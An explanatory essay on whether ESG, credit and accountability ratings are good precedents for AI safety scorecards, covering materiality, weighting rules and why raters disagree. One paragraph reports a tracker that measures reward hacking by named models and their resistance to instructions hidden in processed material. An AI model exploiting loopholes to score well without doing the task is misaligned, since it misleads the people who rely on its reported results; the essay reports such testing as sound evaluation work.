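# ESG ratings and corporate accountability indices as precedents for AI safety ratings

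## What corporate ratings are and how AI developers are graded

A corporate rating is an outside organisation's judgement of a company on a fixed scale, usually of letters or numbers. Credit rating agencies have sold such judgements for more than a century. Research firms serving investors, charities and campaign groups have since added ratings of how companies treat workers, the climate, internet users and patients in poor countries. Since 2023, several groups have also begun to grade AI developers, chiefly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These groups look at how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it publishes, and who inside the company can stop a release. They hope their grades will influence AI companies much as older ratings have influenced other companies. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on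 which older ratings are used for comparison, because the word "rating" covers several different activities.

### Ratings, rankings, indices, audits and certificates

A rating places a company on a scale against a standard, so in principle every company in an industry could earn an A, or an F. A ranking only puts companies in order, so the top company may still perform poorly, and a company can climb just because a competitor got worse. An accountability index, unlike a stock-market index, is a recurring publication that combines many indicators into one score per company. Most of these indices also rank the companies.

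In an audit, an independent examiner checks a company's records or systems against set criteria and signs an opinion on whether they comply. Certification is pass or fail. A certifying body declares that a company, product or process meets a named standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security, and the company may advertise the certificate until it expires or the body withdraws it.

A company hires its auditor and applies for its certificates, often because a law or a large customer requires it to. It may also request a rating, as most bond issuers do, but raters don't need a company's consent to rate it. Consent also affects what evidence the assessor can get. An auditor can ask for ledgers, logs and interviews, and can refuse to sign if the company withholds them. An uninvited rater relies on what the company publishes, what journalists and former employees reveal, and any questionnaire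 answers the company chooses to give.

Ratings also differ from audits and certificates in their consequences. A company that fails an audit can breach its loan agreements or a stock exchange's rules, and one that loses a certificate may lose the customers who required it. The effect of a low rating depends on how others respond. A lender may charge more interest, a recruit may go elsewhere, or a legislator may write the rating into a rule.

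### Four families of older ratings

Credit ratings, the oldest kind of corporate rating, are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. John Moody, a New York publisher, began grading American railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors in a printed manual. Today three agencies (Moody's, S&P Global and Fitch) issue the great majority of credit ratings. Borrowers usually commission and pay for the rating, and they show the agency financial information that the public does not see. Banks, bond funds and regulators use the ratings. Defaults are public and dated, so anyone can check whether low-rated borrowers defaulted more often.

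Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grew out of ethical investing. Churches and other investors wanted to avoid companies involved in tobacco, weapons or apartheid South Africa, and in the 1980s specialist research firms such as EIRIS in Britain and KLD in the United States began identifying those companies for them. Large financial data companies, including MSCI and Morningstar, now dominate the business. They score thousands of companies using annual reports, questionnaires and news coverage, and sell the scores mainly to asset managers. ESG ratings are harder to evaluate than credit ratings because there is no single event, like a default, to check them against.

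An accountability index is a recurring public ranking in which a non-profit judges companies against stated standards of conduct. The Access to Medicine Index, first published by a Dutch foundation in 2008, ranks about twenty of the largest drug companies on what they do for patients in poorer countries. Ranking Digital Rights has scored internet and telephone companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. Governments and charitable foundations pay for most of this work, so the results are free to read. Investors, journalists, officials and the companies' own staff read them, and staff can cite a low score in internal arguments.

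Campaign groups publish scorecards with a narrower aim. Greenpeace launched its *Guide to Greener Electronics* in 2006 to push computer and phone makers to drop toxic chemicals and take back old devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, began awarding stars in 2011 to technology companies that stood up to government demands for user data. Donors to the cause fund these advocacy scorecards, and the criteria are in effect the group's demands. The line between advocacy scorecards and accountability indices is blurry, so it is better to classify a scorecard by what earns points than by how its publisher describes itself.

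### The AI safety scorecards

An AI safety scorecard is a set of grades that an outside body publishes for AI developers' safety practices. Four are well known, and they grade different things.

Researchers at Stanford University published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and a second edition in May 2024. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The index scores their developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about a model's data, abilities and use. It measures openness and only indirectly safety, so a developer that published alarming test results would gain points. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted this design in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to assess 16 companies that had signed voluntary commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no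 indicators and counted only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. He listed what AI companies ought to do for safety, scored the leading developers against the list, and later redid the scorecard from scratch. Unusually for a rater, he admitted in his announcement of the new version, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader reasonably asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

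SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 50% on one it covers moderately well. Saying that the company "may consider" a measure scores lower than committing to it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

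Those marks are low partly because the standard is deliberately aspirational. The standard alone does not explain them, since a framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each point would score 54%. The scores cover only the text of the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, the Emirati company in third place, write its framework.

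Testing AI models directly is separate from rating the companies that develop them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported on a model tracker that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet two other Google models were the hardest to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material they were processing. To turn these results into a grade for Google as a company, a rater would have to decide how much each test should count.

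### How one index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four scorecards. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published its first index in late 2024 and its fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026. That edition was still the latest listed on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

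The institute began by choosing nine companies. It consulted a public leaderboard of model quality, looked for continued investment in frontier systems, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entrant. Its staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, with answers to a questionnaire from the companies that returned it. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

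- risk assessment (6 indicators), on how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities
- current harms (9), which covers benchmark results, privacy, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4), for which the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators
- existential safety (4), on preparations for systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), including protection for whistleblowers
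- information sharing (10)

Seven outside experts graded every company from A to F against an absolute standard, each covering the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought whistleblower protection mattered most in governance could let it decide that grade. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall result.

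| Company | Score | Summer 2026 grade | Winter 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

Because the domain grades are averaged, each domain makes up a sixth of the total however many indicators it has. If reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally, one governance indicator counts for 1/24 of a company's score and one information-sharing indicator for only 1/60. Some of the letter grades were also close calls. On the institute's scale, a B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, and the published grades are consistent with always rounding down. Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04, and OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02. If one reviewer had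 raised OpenAI's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by at least 1/42 of a point, or about 0.024, which is roughly the whole gap. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for any single reviewer to account for.

This is an accountability index in its method, but it partly resembles an advocacy scorecard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reward a company for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against the development of superintelligence. A company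 could reasonably decline to sign that statement and still develop AI carefully.

Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. That may well explain some of its low marks, but not the F for safety frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among the companies that had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul.

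### The argument from precedent

People who publish AI safety scorecards seldom set out in full why they expect them to work. A good part of the case rests on the record of older ratings, and it can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public ratings of companies can be accurate: the better-rated companies really do behave better, or carry less risk.
2. Public ratings can change what companies do.
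3. AI developers resemble the companies that others have rated before, in the respects that made those ratings accurate and influential.
4. So AI safety ratings can be accurate, and can change what AI developers do.

Because the first two premises use the word "can", one example is enough to satisfy each. One accurate credit rating would show accuracy, and one drug company that changed its policy would show influence. But the conclusion is useful only if the same rating is both accurate and influential. The most accurate ratings might depend on access to private data, and the most influential on a law or a good publicist. An influential rating that measured the wrong thing would be worse than none, because companies would put their effort into the wrong thing.

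Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why grades might influence companies. Their reasons build on Alaga and colleagues' work. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes marking frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Once one company has made a commitment, its rivals can hardly call it impractical. A poor grade may hurt a company when it recruits or deals with regulators. A company can use a detailed score to see what to fix, and investors, customers and officials can act on it. These are reasons to expect an effect, but they don't show that one has occurred. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he has a stake in the survey's success, and his own institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened their pledges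 to pause.

A sceptic would probably object most strongly to the claim that AI developers resemble the companies rated before them. Credit agencies can learn from thousands of borrowers and a long history of defaults, whereas the institute has only nine companies, and the disasters covered by its existential safety domain have not happened.

The following sections test each premise against the older ratings, starting with accuracy. Judging a rating's accuracy requires knowing what it is supposed to measure.

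## What a rating measures: risk to the company or harm to others

In accounting, a fact is material if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. ESG raters and regulators borrowed the word and then had to decide whose losses make a fact material.

Under single materiality, a matter counts only if it could affect the company's own finances, such as its sales, its costs or what it pays to borrow. Double materiality adds a second test, which the EU's reporting standards call the impact perspective. This test covers a company's "actual or potential, positive or negative impacts" on people and the environment, wording that MSCI, the largest seller of ESG ratings, cites in a guide for clients. A matter counts if it passes either test. If a factory poisons a river but is unlikely to face a fine, lawsuit or boycott, the pollution counts only under double materiality.

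### McDonald's under both definitions

MSCI's ratings use single materiality. According to its *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024), MSCI picks two to seven environmental and social issues for each industry, adds governance for every company, and scores each from 0 to 10. It takes a weighted average, adjusts it by comparing the company with others in its industry, and converts the result to a letter from AAA down to CCC. An oil company rated AAA therefore manages its financial risks better than other oil companies do. A new version of the model took effect in March 2026, but MSCI (2026) still defines the ratings as relative to industry and limited to issues that may bring the company losses or benefits.

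Bloomberg's *How to Get an ESG Rating Upgrade* summarises what Bloomberg Businessweek reporters found in 2021 when they read MSCI's explanations for 155 upgrades it had given to large American companies between January 2020 and June 2021. MSCI cited an actual cut in emissions as a key reason for only one upgrade. Companies earned others by adopting an ethics policy or surveying their staff once a year. Most of the environmental reasons concerned whether a company had enough water for its own operations, not whether its neighbours had enough. The reporters concluded that the ratings measure "the risk the world poses to the company and its bottom line", and MSCI did not dispute it. Many investors had assumed that the ratings measured a company's harm to others. Bloomberg's parent company also sells ESG ratings, so it competes with MSCI.

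The investigation's best-known example was McDonald's. According to a student blog at Wellesley College, the company generated more greenhouse gas in 2019 than Portugal, and emissions from its restaurants and suppliers had grown 7% since 2015. MSCI left these emissions out of the rating because it saw them as neither a risk nor an opportunity for McDonald's itself. In April 2021, MSCI raised the company's rating, citing new measures on waste and recycling.

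A rater using double materiality would have had to count the emissions as well as the recycling. A few recycling measures hardly outweigh a country's worth of greenhouse gas, so the company's environmental grade would probably have gone down in the same month that MSCI's went up. Each grade would be correct for what it measures. In assessing the credit of food retailers and restaurants, S&P Global similarly concluded that environmental and social issues matter more to the public than to lenders, because the companies can pass costs on to their customers.

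MSCI's defence is that critics misunderstand what its rating measures. *Climate Matters*, an undated MSCI note with data up to September 2021, says the rating measures how well a company manages risks to its own value, not whether the company is "good" for society. MSCI accepts that a company's rating can rise while its emissions rise, either because climate has little weight in its industry or because its rivals' emissions are growing faster. It adds that climate does count where it is financially important. For example, the oil and gas producers with the lowest emissions per dollar of revenue had the highest environmental scores.

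That is a fair defence of the method, though a producer that doubles its output at the same efficiency emits twice as much without scoring worse on this measure. It is a weaker defence of the name, because few people who see "AAA" beside "environmental" would guess that the environment's condition affects the rating only when it costs the company money.

### Whose losses should count

Investors have good reasons to want single materiality. A pension fund's trustees owe a duty to its members, and they need to know which shares are likely to lose value. Measuring in money also lets a rater compare a data breach with a polluted river, and check its ratings against financial results. MSCI reports on its current *ESG Ratings* page that the shares of top-rated companies outperformed those of low-rated ones between 2012 and 2024, chiefly because their earnings were better. MSCI sells these ratings,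 so its finding deserves some suspicion, and well-run companies may simply have both better earnings and better policies. Still, the comparison tests what MSCI claims to measure, and a rater of social impact would struggle to name an equivalent test.

Single materiality still takes some harm to others into account. MSCI starts with the damage an industry does, then asks which of those harms might become unexpected costs for the companies (MSCI, 2020). So a harm enters the rating once a regulator, court or customer looks likely to make the company pay for it.

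The main objection to rating risk to the company is that the rating will tend to miss harm where the law is weak or the victims are poor, which is where an outside judgement would be most useful. Comparing companies within an industry makes this worse, because a harm they all cause doesn't distinguish one from another. NYU Stern's *World May Be Better Without ESG Investing* cites a company that sells 700 billion cigarettes a year and still joined a Dow Jones index of sustainable companies. There is also a financial objection. A large pension fund owns shares in most of the economy, so a cost that one company pushes onto others may reduce the value of the fund's other holdings, and a rating of one company's finances leaves that out.

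Single materiality has a further defect for AI developers, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An accident that bankrupts a developer therefore causes them the same financial loss whether it kills a hundred people or a million. A purely financial rating would cover copyright suits, privacy fines and lost customers, but would barely distinguish between a serious accident and a catastrophe.

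The Future of Life Institute rates harm to others, and says it wants to counterbalance competitive pressures that may reward profit over safety. Strictly speaking, its index doesn't use double materiality, because none of its indicators measures risk to the developer's own finances. The same is true in principle of IQ Plus, a rating sold by the French company EcoVadis, whose stated aim is to assess a company's impact on sustainability issues (EcoVadis, 2026). A lender or insurer could reasonably want a separate financial rating of AI developers, but it would be a mistake to read a rating of harm as a rating of financial risk, or the reverse.

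Reporting standards have split along the same line. The International Sustainability Standards Board, whose standards take effect where governments adopt them, uses single materiality, under which companies must report sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect their cash flow, access to finance or cost of capital. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires double materiality, under which companies must also report their effects on others. In early 2026, a package called the Omnibus limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. As of late 2026, the directive therefore covers far fewer companies than the EU first planned, but it still requires double materiality of those that remain. MSCI serves clients who use either approach, and sells a separate impact assessment to those who need one.

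### Policies, practices and outcomes

Two raters who both care about harm to others can still differ in whether they measure policies, practices or outcomes. A policy is what a company has written down or promised, a practice is what its staff do, and an outcome is what happens as a result. For example, a company may have a policy that limits who can see customers' data, may or may not enforce it, and may or may not suffer a leak.

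Older raters rely heavily on policies because companies publish them and they are easy to compare. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Process* (2022) lists 150 metrics for policies and programmes against 20 for performance. In a sample score that MSCI (2026) presented to clients, an unnamed electronics company gets 9.0 out of 10 for privacy from ten indicators, such as the scope of its data protection policy, how many employees it trains and how often it audits its systems. None of the ten counts leaked records. MSCI then deducts 1.3 for incidents, which leaves 7.7. The numbers are illustrative, and MSCI says its new model gives more attention to performance, but a company with good policies and programmes on paper starts from a high score.

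The Future of Life Institute says its safety frameworks domain covers published documents, its risk assessment domain covers "implemented assessments", and its current harms domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes". The indicators are more mixed than those descriptions suggest, so the table below classifies the domains by their indicators.

| Domain | Mainly measures | Also counts |
|---|---|---|
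| Safety frameworks | Policies | |
| Governance and accountability | Policies, including the company's legal structure | How the company treats staff who raise concerns |
| Risk assessment | Practices | |
| Existential safety | Practices, including published research | Written strategies |
| Information sharing | Practices of disclosure | Signatures on codes and pledges |
| Current harms | Outcomes, mostly on laboratory tests | Safeguards such as watermarking; policies on military use |

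The distinction matters within a single grade, as Meta's governance results show. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. A rater who read only the policy would have given Meta a higher grade.

Only one of the six domains is mainly about outcomes, and four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, which measure how a model behaves in tests, not what happened to people who used it. One indicator covers serious real-world incidents, and it would make up just under 2% of the overall score if the domain's indicators were weighted equally. The institute concedes that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm.

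The index should not measure outcomes alone, because they arrive late and depend partly on luck. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. One with a 5% chance each year still has about a 77% chance, so five years without a disaster would be weak evidence of which developer was safer. For the worst risks, a rater has to rely on practices, and often on policies when it can't see the practices. It should publish the evidence on outcomes, practices and policies separately, so that readers can see how much of a grade depends on promises.

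### Averages and minimum rules

A rater that has measured several things must still combine them. Because the institute averages its six domain scores, strength in one area offsets weakness in another. If a company raises its information sharing grade from D (1.0) to B+ (3.3) and nothing else changes, its overall score goes up by

(3.3 − 1.0) / 6 ≈ 0.38

A company can raise its overall grade by improving its information sharing while its existential safety grade stays the same. In the Summer 2026 edition, xAI had a D for information sharing and an overall score of 0.65, an F. Matching Anthropic's B+ in that one domain would lift xAI's overall score to about 1.03, a D. xAI could do this largely by publishing more documents and signing more codes, without changing how it tests its models or who can stop a release.

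An alternative is to cap the overall grade at the lowest domain grade. An average is never lower than its lowest component, so the overall grade would always equal the lowest domain grade. On the Summer 2026 results, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

Whether that is fairer depends on how the domains work together. Some safety measures depend on each other. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody has the authority to delay the release. Averaging the scores for such measures is misleading, so a minimum rule is right. Other measures back each other up, as when a company both trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors its users. A strong backup partly makes up for a weak first defence, and an average reflects that better.

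The minimum rule has practical faults too. Meta, at 1.32, would get the same F as Mistral, at 0.33, and would gain nothing from improving five of its six domains. One harsh reviewer or badly chosen indicator could decide a company's whole grade. The result also depends on how the rater divides the domains, since splitting one domain into two can lower a company's minimum but never raise it.

MSCI's ratings are averages, but a company can't receive AAA if it falls below a minimum standard of governance or is directly involved in an ongoing controversy that MSCI classes as very severe. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) describes an earlier version of the model that gave governance much more weight when a company scored below 2 out of 10 on it, which made a very bad score harder to offset.

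An AI safety scorecard could borrow the idea by capping each company's overall grade at one full letter above its grade in its weakest domain. If an F counts as 0, that rule would have changed only Meta's grade in the Summer 2026 edition, from D+ to D. But Anthropic's overall grade of C+ would already be at its ceiling, because it got a D+ for existential safety. To earn a B-, it would have to improve its preparations for more powerful systems, whereas under the present rule a small gain in any domain would be enough.

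One letter and equal weights are both arbitrary choices. MSCI's *ESG Industry Materiality Map* reports that its industry-specific weights outperformed equal ones over a 13-year study. MSCI could make this comparison because it had financial results to check against. The Future of Life Institute has no such results, so it has to justify its weights by argument.

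## Why raters disagree

ESG raters disagree most about how well a company is doing on the topics they have in common, and second most about which topics to cover. Differences in weights account for very little of the disagreement, even though weights are so hard to justify.

### How far ESG ratings diverge

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence. It compares the 2014 scores that six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave to the 924 companies they had all rated, along with the 709 indicators behind the raters' scores. The correlation between two raters' scores, which is 1 if they move exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across the fifteen pairs of raters, with a mean of 0.54. The raters agreed least about governance, where the mean correlation was 0.30.

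A correlation of 0.54 allows large differences. Another rater gave below-average scores to some companies in the top tenth of Sustainalytics' ratings. In an earlier draft of the paper, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2020) found that only 15 companies were in every rater's top fifth, although a fifth of the sample is about 184 companies.

The mean correlation between ESG raters depends on which raters are in the sample. The first draft of Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's paper (2019) compared five raters, whose mean correlation was 0.61 according to MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*. In the published version, the mean fell to 0.54, probably mostly because the sample now included MSCI, whose ratings correlate unusually poorly with the others.

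These figures are also old. Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2017 data, without KLD, and got similar results, but at least MSCI has changed its model since then. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the 2014 correlations to describe the problem and does not test them on newer ratings.

Chatterji and colleagues showed in 2016 that raters of corporate responsibility disagree. Berg and colleagues summarise that work as finding two causes: raters define responsibility differently, and they measure the same thing inconsistently. Chatterji and colleagues had only a small part of the raters' indicators, so they could not work out how much each cause contributed.

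### Why credit raters agree more

ESG raters agree with each other far less than credit rating agencies do. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at about 0.99, a figure that Berg and colleagues calculated from a 1998 dataset by replacing letter grades with whole numbers, and which they offer only as an illustration. Because the scale is long, the two agencies could differ by one step on a third of borrowers and still have that correlation.

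Credit agencies agree with one another more than ESG raters do, mainly because they forecast one observable event, a default. An agency that has been too generous to airlines will see more of them default than its grades implied, and can correct its method. Its competitors see the same defaults and can adjust their own methods. Credit agencies also start from similar numbers, because accounting standards have had a century to mature.

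In a later summary of the research, Berg (2025) concludes that ESG ratings will keep diverging because they lack a single measurable outcome. Agreement would not prove the ratings accurate, since two agencies using the same faulty model would agree and both be wrong.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and separated three sources of divergence. Scope divergence arises when one rater covers a category that another leaves out. Measurement divergence arises when two raters score a company differently in the same category. Weight divergence arises when raters give a category different importance.

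The method treats a rating as a weighted sum: multiply each category score by its weight and add up the results. This simple rule reproduces the raters' real scores well, explaining between 79% and 99% of their variation. For any one company, the gap between rater A and rater B then splits into three parts:

Rating A − Rating B = scope + measurement + weight

- Scope is the total that A's rating gets from categories only A covers, minus the total that B's rating gets from categories only B covers.
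- Measurement is the difference between A's and B's scores in each shared category, multiplied by a common weight and added up.
- Weight is what remains. For each shared category, take A's score times (A's weight − common weight), subtract B's score times (B's weight − common weight), and add up the results.

The common weight is a compromise between the two raters' own weights. The researchers estimated it statistically, but the midpoint is enough for a small example. Suppose two raters score a mining company, where 0 is average, +1 is good and −1 is bad.

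| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pollution | −1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | +1 | 0.2 | not covered | | |

Both raters think the company pollutes too much. They disagree about labour because A looks at staff turnover, which is low, while B counts lawsuits by employees, which are numerous. A's rating is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, and B's is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, so the gap is 1.4. It splits as follows:

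- Scope: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- Measurement: (1 − (−1)) × 0.5 + (−1 − (−1)) × 0.4 = 1.0
- Weight: (−1) × (0.3 − 0.4) − (−1) × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2

If both raters switched to the common weights, the gap would only shrink from 1.4 to 1.2.

Refinitiv gave the mining company Barrick Gold a standardised score of 0.52, while KLD gave it −1.10. Berg and colleagues attributed 0.77 of the gap to measurement, 0.42 to weight and 0.41 to scope. The raters' different assessments of Barrick's pay practices accounted for about a third of the gap. Refinitiv also scored Barrick on taxes, which KLD did not cover.

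Averaged over all pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The low figure for weight is more certain than the exact split between the other two, because when Berg and colleagues tried a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement and weight was still minor. Scope is also the largest source of divergence in every pair that includes MSCI, because MSCI scores how relevant each issue is to a particular company and the other raters have no equivalent.

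The split also depends on how similar two indicators must be to count as measuring the same thing. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have had to attribute all the divergence to scope, because the raters had none in common. With broader categories than the researchers' own, measurement's share of the divergence rose to 60%.

Some of the measurement divergence is hard to excuse. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet two raters' scores on this question had a correlation of only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that have pledged to follow certain principles, the correlation was 0.92. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions about the same companies.

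Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that more disclosure is associated with more disagreement among raters. A longer report gives raters more facts to choose from and interpret. If a company publishes its accident rate for the first time, one rater may reward it for openness and another may mark it down for the accidents. Disclosure still helps because a published figure replaces a guess. Berg told MIT Sloan that when a company does not release a figure, such as how many women it has in management, raters look for substitutes, which may be misleading. Regulators who require more disclosure may therefore get better-informed ratings without getting more similar ones.

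### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that raters' errors are not entirely random, so an investor can't rely on averaging several ratings to cancel most of them out. A rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others too, even after allowing for how the other raters see the company. The researchers call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

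To measure the rater effect, they checked how well different pieces of information predicted category scores. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding which rater had judged it raised this to 38%. When they allowed for each company's typical score in each category, adding the rater's identity raised the figure from 47% to 62%. The rater effect therefore accounts for 15 or 16 percentage points. Companies that really are good at many things at once would not produce this result, because their quality should appear in every rater's scores.

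The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest a few possibilities. Rating agencies may assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so that an analyst's general opinion of a company influences every score. Some raters also refuse to give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered, so a company that skips half the questionnaire will do badly in many categories at once, regardless of its conduct.

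A strong halo means that a long list of categories contains less information than it appears to. In the 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues found that a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in companies' overall scores in S&P Global's ratings, but only 13% in MSCI's. This second test provides weaker evidence of a halo, since some categories may be correlated for good reasons.

### Whether disagreement makes ratings worthless

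When six raters give a company six different grades, readers may conclude that at most one is right and that nobody knows which. *The Economist* argued in 2022 that ESG ratings are too noisy and that investors should focus on the environment, or even on carbon emissions alone.

The ratings agree far too often to be pure noise. If six raters graded at random, a given company would have a 0.000064 chance (0.2 to the sixth power) of being in the top fifth of all six, so we would expect 0.06 such companies among 924. There were 15, and another 23 were in the bottom fifth of all six. Berg and colleagues also found that raters agreed more closely about poorly rated companies than about highly rated ones, so an investor can be more confident in avoiding the worst companies than in picking the best.

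Two raters who disagree can both be right if they chose different scopes or weights, because they are answering different questions. An investor who cares about lobbying should prefer a rater that covers it. Berg and colleagues accept such differences as legitimate, and even useful, because investors disagree about what matters. They see measurement divergence as the real problem, if one thinks ratings should rest on facts that anyone can check.

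Raters can measure the same thing differently without any of them being wrong. For a mining company, staff turnover and lawsuits are both reasonable evidence of labour practices, and a reader who knows which one a rater uses is not misled. But when raters disagree about who chairs a board, at least one of them has made a mistake or used old data. The 56% of divergence attributed to measurement includes both kinds of disagreement, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the divergence is error.

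Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, compared ESG ratings with stock returns and estimated that more than 60% of a typical ESG score is noise. Noise weakens the measured relationship between a rating and anything else, so if 60% of the variation in a rating is noise, a simple comparison will show only about 40% of the true relationship. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each agency's ratings from other agencies' ratings, then compared returns with the predictions, which reflect what the raters have in common. The estimated relationship more than doubled and became statistically significant.

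The underlying working paper, *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* by Berg, Kölbel and colleagues, reports a median increase by a factor of 2.1, and similar results for profitability. That would put the noise at slightly over half, so the estimate is rough. By either figure, a single rating still contains a good deal of information.

The method works only if raters' mistakes are independent. If a well-written sustainability report impresses all of them, the method will treat their shared mistake as signal. A link between ratings and stock returns also doesn't show that the ratings identify companies that do less harm. Some of the project's funders are investment firms that could use better ESG data, though the researchers have been frank about how poor the current data are.

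### Whether to standardise the ratings

Even legitimate disagreement between raters can weaken a company's reason to make an improvement, because the improvement may raise its grade from one rater but not from another. Regulators could respond by imposing a single method on all raters.

Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose this. A compulsory method would make today's imperfect measures permanent, show companies exactly what to manipulate, and remove the incentive to develop something better. They add that no single set of weights could represent everyone who uses the ratings. To see why, suppose three investors rank three issues in order of importance:

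- the first puts climate ahead of corruption, and corruption ahead of labour
- the second puts corruption ahead of labour, and labour ahead of climate
- the third puts labour ahead of climate, and climate ahead of corruption

Two of the three investors rank climate above corruption, two rank corruption above labour, and two rank labour above climate. A majority vote therefore ranks the issues in a circle, although each investor's own ranking is consistent.

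They would standardise what companies disclose rather than the ratings themselves. They also want regulators to require raters to explain their methods, and raters to report scores under a shared set of categories so that users can compare them. They expect the remaining divergence to be "divergence in opinion, not disagreement about facts". That seems optimistic given Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi's finding, though common definitions may help more than longer disclosures.

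Cai and colleagues want ratings to agree more. They propose testing raters' methods against shared benchmark datasets, built with help from language models and checked by human experts. Such a dataset could catch factual errors, such as naming the wrong person as a board's chair, but it could not settle whether a rating should cover lobbying. The proposal also favours data from companies already recognised for sustainability, so the benchmark would be influenced by some of the judgements it is meant to test. Standardising makes sense for plain facts, but users have good reasons to want different scopes and weights.

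### Comparing the AI scorecards

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI are the obvious AI raters to compare, but their ratings overlap very little. SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, which make up one-sixth of the institute's overall score. Only five of the nine companies the institute grades have published full frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute's grades for those frameworks follow that order, from a B- for Anthropic to a D for xAI. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first.

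That match is weak evidence that either rater is right. A rater who picked the leader at random from the five companies would choose Anthropic one time in five. Complete rankings would be stronger evidence only if they agreed almost perfectly. Two random rankings of five companies would be identical or differ by a single swap of adjacent companies about 4% of the time, so any looser agreement could easily be luck.

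The two raters are not fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this domain. If those indicators leave out something important, both raters will miss it, and their agreement will not show that anything is missing.

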